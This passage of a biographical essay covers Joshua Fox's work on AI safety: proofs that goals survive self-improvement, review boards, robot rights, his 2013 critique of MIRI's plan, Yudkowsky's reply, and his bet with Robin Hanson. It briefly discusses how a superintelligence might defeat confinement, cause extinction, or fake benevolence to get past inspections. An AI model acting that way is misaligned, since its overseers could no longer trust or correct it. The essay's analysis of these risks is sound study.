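They also disagreed with people who feared that machines would enslave humanity. Ruling people might be useful to an AI of roughly human ability, but a superintelligence would not need human help. If its goals were wrong, it would probably cause human extinction as a side effect, as the institute had warned.

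### Goals that survive self-improvement

Yampolskiy and Fox's "grand challenge" was to design a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each version of the AI would produce a proof, checkable by outsiders, that it and any planned upgrade were safe. They regarded confining an AI in sealed hardware as a temporary precaution that a superintelligence might defeat.

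They listed several obstacles. Complex systems contain more errors, and a single bug could void the guarantee. A hardware fault could alter a program that was correct when finished. They also listed a mathematical obstacle, Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs.

Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, then it can also prove *P* itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every *P* could therefore prove every statement, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove, in general, that what it proves is true.

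This matters for an AI that is deciding whether to build a successor. Ideally, the AI could prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor reasons in the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules out this general guarantee. The AI could prove it for a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation might have to use a weaker system than the one before. MIRI lists several papers on this problem from 2013, including one by Benja Fallenstein on an infinitely descending sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent.

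Yampolskiy and Fox wrote only that the theorem "may" make such proofs of safety impossible. They also saw one advantage in that an AI with good goals would want to keep them, so it would be a powerful ally in solving the problem.

They acknowledged that some researchers thought the challenge had no solution, and Yampolskiy later argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he told Fridman that he did not think developers had yet made any system safe at its level of capability. He added that every large language model he knew of had been pushed into doing something its developers did not intend. That is evidence that current safeguards are unreliable, but it doesn't show that lasting safe goals are impossible.

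### Review boards and robot rights

Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to restrict research until someone solved the safety problem. They considered it unethical to work on AGI without first designing carefully for safety, and proposed boards of experts to review AI projects, like those that review medical experiments. A board would decide whether a project was narrow, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, or might lead to AGI. It could supervise projects of the second kind, limit their funding, or ban them partly or completely.

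They cited university review boards and the 1975 Asilomar guidelines on genetic engineering as precedents. Biologists had largely followed the guidelines despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them. Sorting AI projects in advance could be harder, because a program trained to predict the next word of a text might have looked as narrow as a spellchecker.

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test their models and report on them. The boards that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted would instead have judged projects beforehand and could have stopped them.

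In the paper, Yampolskiy and Fox also opposed automatically giving rights to intelligent machines. They thought that people should build machines as tools, with no desire for freedom or status and no capacity to suffer, so that the machines would have no claim to rights. They advised against making AIs look very human, because people might feel pressure to grant them rights by mistake. Machines can also copy themselves easily, which would cause problems if each copy had a vote.

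Yampolskiy and Fox's argument against rights for machines was mainly advice about what to build. They accepted that an AGI might feel pain, especially if its makers modeled it on humans, and that some experiments on it would then be unethical. They denied rights only to machines without the characteristics that give people moral status. They did not say what rights a machine should have if someone ignored their advice and built one that could suffer.

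## His questions about the institute's plan, his bet and his later public work

A few months after he and Yampolskiy published a paper calling for AIs that could prove their own safety, Fox asked what would happen if somebody built an AGI before such proofs existed. He raised the question in "Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan", a January 2013 LessWrong post in which he and Kaj Sotala, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (SI), criticized the institute's plan as insiders.

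Fox and Sotala described a two-step plan. The institute would work out a complete theory of Friendly AI, then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. The theory would have to explain how an AI should make decisions, including decisions about changing itself, and how to specify human values precisely. The second step worried them more because almost nobody else was working on the theory, but the institute had no comparable lead in building anything.

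### The case for imperfect safety

Other teams were working on what Fox and Sotala called heuristic AGI, which is built from imperfect methods that work in practice and has no proof of safety. Their example was OpenCog, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that combined many techniques in one large, messy system. A team free to use whatever worked would probably finish before one that also had to prove its design safe.

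Some people at the institute expected their theory to also be the best guide to building an AGI, which would cancel that advantage. Fox and Sotala responded by citing AIXI, the mathematical model of a perfect agent. Programmers had built small working versions only by departing from the mathematics. They argued that the institute's AGI would need similar compromises, so the program that ran would differ slightly from the one in the proof.

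The proof could also be wrong. Yudkowsky himself had written that people should not be completely certain even of mathematical beliefs. A computer can now check every step of a proof, but not whether the proof starts from the definition of "safe" that people needed.

Fox and Sotala therefore wanted some effort to go into stopgaps, such as ways of confining an early AGI or preventing its parts from interacting badly. They illustrated the choice with invented numbers. A 10% chance of achieving complete safety gives a 10% chance of a safe outcome, while a 40% chance of achieving a measure that is only 40% safe gives a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4).

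The comparison depends heavily on the second 40%. If the stopgap were less than 25% safe, the long shot at complete safety would be better. Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to pursue both. If the two efforts were independent and neither took resources from the other, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.84), or about 24%. That estimate is too high, because a finished theory is useless if somebody else's AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

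They accepted that working on theory alone would be justified if the first AGI were sure to become a superintelligence almost at once and every heuristic design were sure to go wrong. The only hope would then be a proof, even if the chance of finding one was small. But they didn't think anyone knew this, and they wrote that an intuitive estimate of 99% should count as about 70%. They also allowed that the people building heuristic AGIs might be better placed to make them safe, in which case the institute should at least offer those people its ideas.

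### Yudkowsky's reply and the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky replied that the post misrepresented the institute's thinking, and he criticized the 40% figure. He said he had seen many people give their own safety ideas a 40% chance of working when he was sure the ideas had none. He argued that people who settled for such an idea would never examine it closely enough to find out why it failed.

His main example was an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite carries a one-in-a-billion risk of corrupting the AI's goals, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the goals are still intact after *n* rewrites is then (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. After a billion rewrites this is about 37%, so the chance of corruption is about 63%. After ten billion, it is more than 99.99%.

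Keeping the total risk over a billion rewrites below 1% would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per rewrite. Nobody could establish a figure that small by testing, so Yudkowsky wanted something more like a proof. He did not claim that a proof would make an AI perfectly safe, since the theory behind it could still be mistaken, but that risk would arise only once. He thought it might be possible to remove the repeated risk because computer chips behave so predictably.

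This is a strong answer to the arithmetic in the post. If a stopgap leaves the repeated risk in place, its 40% and the 16% both drop to nearly zero. But the calculation assumes that the risk never falls and that nobody can undo a mistake. If the first rewrite had a 1% risk and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2% however many rewrites followed.

Sotala answered that the dispute depended on how fast the takeoff would be. In a fast one, an AI might rewrite itself an enormous number of times before anyone could look at the result. In a slow one, people could examine each version and discard the bad ones, so a stopgap would only have to last until the next inspection. They could also use early AGIs to learn how to make later ones safe.

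The speed of takeoff seems to be the main disagreement, but a slow takeoff would not settle everything in Fox and Sotala's favor. Inspections help only if people can tell when a machine's goals have gone wrong, and Fox and Yampolskiy had already argued that a capable AI might fake benevolence.

### What became of the plan

In 2026 the leading AI systems are neural networks that companies built without proofs of safety. Fox and Sotala were right that such teams would outpace the institute, although OpenCog was a poor guide to how they would build their systems. Engineers train these networks on huge amounts of data instead of assembling them from parts they understand. They then rely on further training, testing and monitoring to make the networks safer. These are imperfect measures of the general kind Fox and Sotala wanted people to develop.

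So far, the process also looks more like Sotala's slow case. People decide when to train a new model and can test it before release, so there have been dozens of generations, not a billion. Yudkowsky was describing a later stage, in which AI redesigns itself without waiting for people, and the record to date cannot show that he was wrong.

The institute mostly continued with theory. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, reviewed its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). From 2013 the institute concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealized agent should reason and decide. In 2017 it turned to research that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote in December 2020 that this newer research had "largely failed".

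That verdict was about the 2017 program, not the earlier plan that Fox and Sotala questioned. MIRI has not disowned the earlier work so directly. In a 2025 discussion of that year's MIRI fundraiser, one employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. But the plan was to make AI safe, which would have been a greater achievement than producing influential ideas. MIRI now writes on its About page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

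MIRI has responded by trying to stop the race. It wants governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave public communication and policy as its new top priority. Bourgon also described a fallback in case governments will not agree to a halt yet. They could build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Fox had also wanted a fallback, but a technical one that would be ready when somebody built an AGI.

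The new priority partly reversed the narrowing toward research that Fox applauded in "The Singularity Wars", although MIRI's publicity is now about AI rather than technology or rationality in general. One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that MIRI should do more technical work on safety standards, including experiments. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) instead reported parting ways with its agent foundations researchers. A reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause would not support the research that the pause was meant to make time for.

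### The bet with Robin Hanson

Fox had a second disagreement about what the first AGIs would be like, and this time he bet money on it. According to Fox's own page, he challenged Robin Hanson "to put his money where his mouth is" while reviewing a draft of Hanson's book on brain emulations. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer copy of a particular human brain. Hanson expected ems to come to dominate first, while Fox expected AGI engineered from scratch to do so.

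They announced the bet in August 2013. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, and Hanson, on his blog, published the same terms:

- The test comes when non-biological intelligence of at least human level routinely controls more computing power than ordinary people do. Human brains count as computing power for this purpose.
- Hanson wins if emulation-based AGI controls more of the machines' share at that point. Otherwise Fox wins.
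- The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in 2013 in funds tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has become.
- The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense, for instance if nobody can say which devices control which others.

A few days later they added a scale for deciding borderline cases. It runs from a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain to general algorithms of the sort found in AI journals in 2013. The winner depends on which end the dominant AGI is closer to.

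The odds were even, which shows only that each man thought his own side at least as likely to win as the other's, not how confident he was. Hanson invited others to name the odds and amounts they would accept, because a range of offers would be more informative than a single bet.

Hanson argued that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes are hard to rebuild from scratch because they have adapted in great detail to their surroundings. People therefore usually modify such systems or carry most of their detail into a new framework. The human mind is among the most intricate systems known, and the world economy has adapted to it. Hanson therefore expected machines that inherited the mind's detail wholesale to outcompete machines whose makers had to reinvent it.

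Language models give this argument some support, because their makers avoided reinventing much of what people know by training them on human writing. But on the scale that Fox and Hanson agreed on for their bet, the models are much closer to Fox's end.

Forecasters have also strongly favored Fox's side. Hanson later made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett, who posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet* on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Around September 2024, the 71 users who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance.

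Even so, Fox has not won the bet yet. It concerns when machines will control more computing power than people do, and the human side includes billions of brains. People also still decide what most computers are used for, even when an AI does the work.

MIRI's leaders now hope for something like the future in which Fox loses his bet. Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky would rather see humanity enhance its own intelligence, for example through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

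### Betting on extreme futures

Fox wrote in the announcement that MIRI expected technology to have an extreme effect, good or bad, which could make bets impossible to settle. The bettors might be dead, money might be worthless, or somebody might have copied one of the bettors thousands of times.

One way around this is to bet on what people will believe later, when they know more. Muehlhauser suggested choosing 20 younger people with good judgment and asking them in 2040 whether emulation or engineered AGI was more likely to come first. Fox also considered retirement savings. A 20-year-old who is sure that the economy will end in 2040 has no reason to save, but most people who fail to save just don't plan ahead, so a lack of savings is weak evidence of what someone believes.

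Fox also proposed betting on milestones for MIRI and its ideas. He listed several that had already passed, including a budget above $500,000 a year, a fourth peer-reviewed paper, a lecture in an accredited university course and an article in a popular science magazine. He admitted that these were weak evidence that the ideas were right. They were even weaker than he said, because the magazine article was probably his own, and he had lectured in graduate seminars at Tel Aviv University in 2011 and 2012.

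He listed discussion of the intelligence explosion on the floor of Congress or in another parliament as a future milestone. Something close to it happened in 2023, when, according to Bourgon, then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened an AI forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

### Writing for the public

The magazine article appeared in May 2012 in *Galileo*, an Israeli popular science monthly, and Fox followed it with a live question-and-answer session. He calls it the first article on superintelligence in any popular science magazine, a claim that is hard to check and depends on how narrowly one defines the subject. The title, which means "Superhuman Intelligence, Unhuman Intelligence", is a pun in Hebrew, where the two adjectives sound alike and differ by one letter.

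He also wrote articles for the LessWrong wiki, including one on acausal trade, the idea that two agents that cannot communicate or affect each other might still cooperate if each can predict how the other reasons. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same only for an agent that reasons this way. Fox learned of the idea in 2012 from Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute, and said his article was apparently the only introduction to the subject.

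In 2011, Fox wrote pieces for *H+ Magazine* on subjects including transhumanism and Judaism, and planning for retirement when civilization may be about to end. Another piece compared transhumanism with nineteenth-century socialism. He used the comparison again on LessWrong, where he asked how people would notice if the ideas of MIRI and LessWrong were "massively confused". Fox wrote that many leading intellectuals had once embraced socialism as scientific and rational, and it had turned out to be a horrible way to arrange society. He argued that LessWrong's members could not defend their ideas by saying that they really were rational, because the socialists had thought the same of themselves.

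The comparison is a good warning against trusting a movement's opinion of itself, but it doesn't provide a way to test that opinion. Fox came closer to one when he asked for specific examples of what people had gained from the Center for Applied Rationality's training, preferably with numbers, such as a debt paid off or a better grade average.

Fox could be just as blunt about his own profession. He wrote that after learning to "crank out patents", he first felt like an inventor, then enjoyed how easily one could exploit the system, and finally found it awful. He based a blog post, "The evil engineer's guide to patents", on the experience.

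### Donations, meetups and translations

Fox said in a LessWrong comment that he was giving $100 a month and would continue, but he did not name the recipient. When his employer held a charity fair, he wrote a check to his favorite charity for about as much as the whole event had raised. He and three other members of LessWrong's Tel Aviv group also gave to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality in honor of a friend's wedding. Later he asked LessWrong's readers for the most effective way to donate toward reducing the risk from AGI, rather than assuming it was still MIRI.

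According to DevOpsDays, Fox organizes meetups in Tel Aviv and elsewhere for readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In 2020 and 2021 he ran a series of online meetups, with speakers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Vassar spoke at one in 2021. Fox later said that inviting him was a mistake and apologized to anyone he had offended, but he still believed that letting someone speak is generally nothing to fear.

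The newer items on Fox's page include a Yiddish version of an essay on transhumanism, and Hebrew and Yiddish versions of Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander's essay is about how competition can force everyone to give up things they value, because whoever refuses loses to someone who doesn't. Fox and Sotala feared the same thing in 2013, warning that a team unconstrained by safety would be the first to build an AGI.
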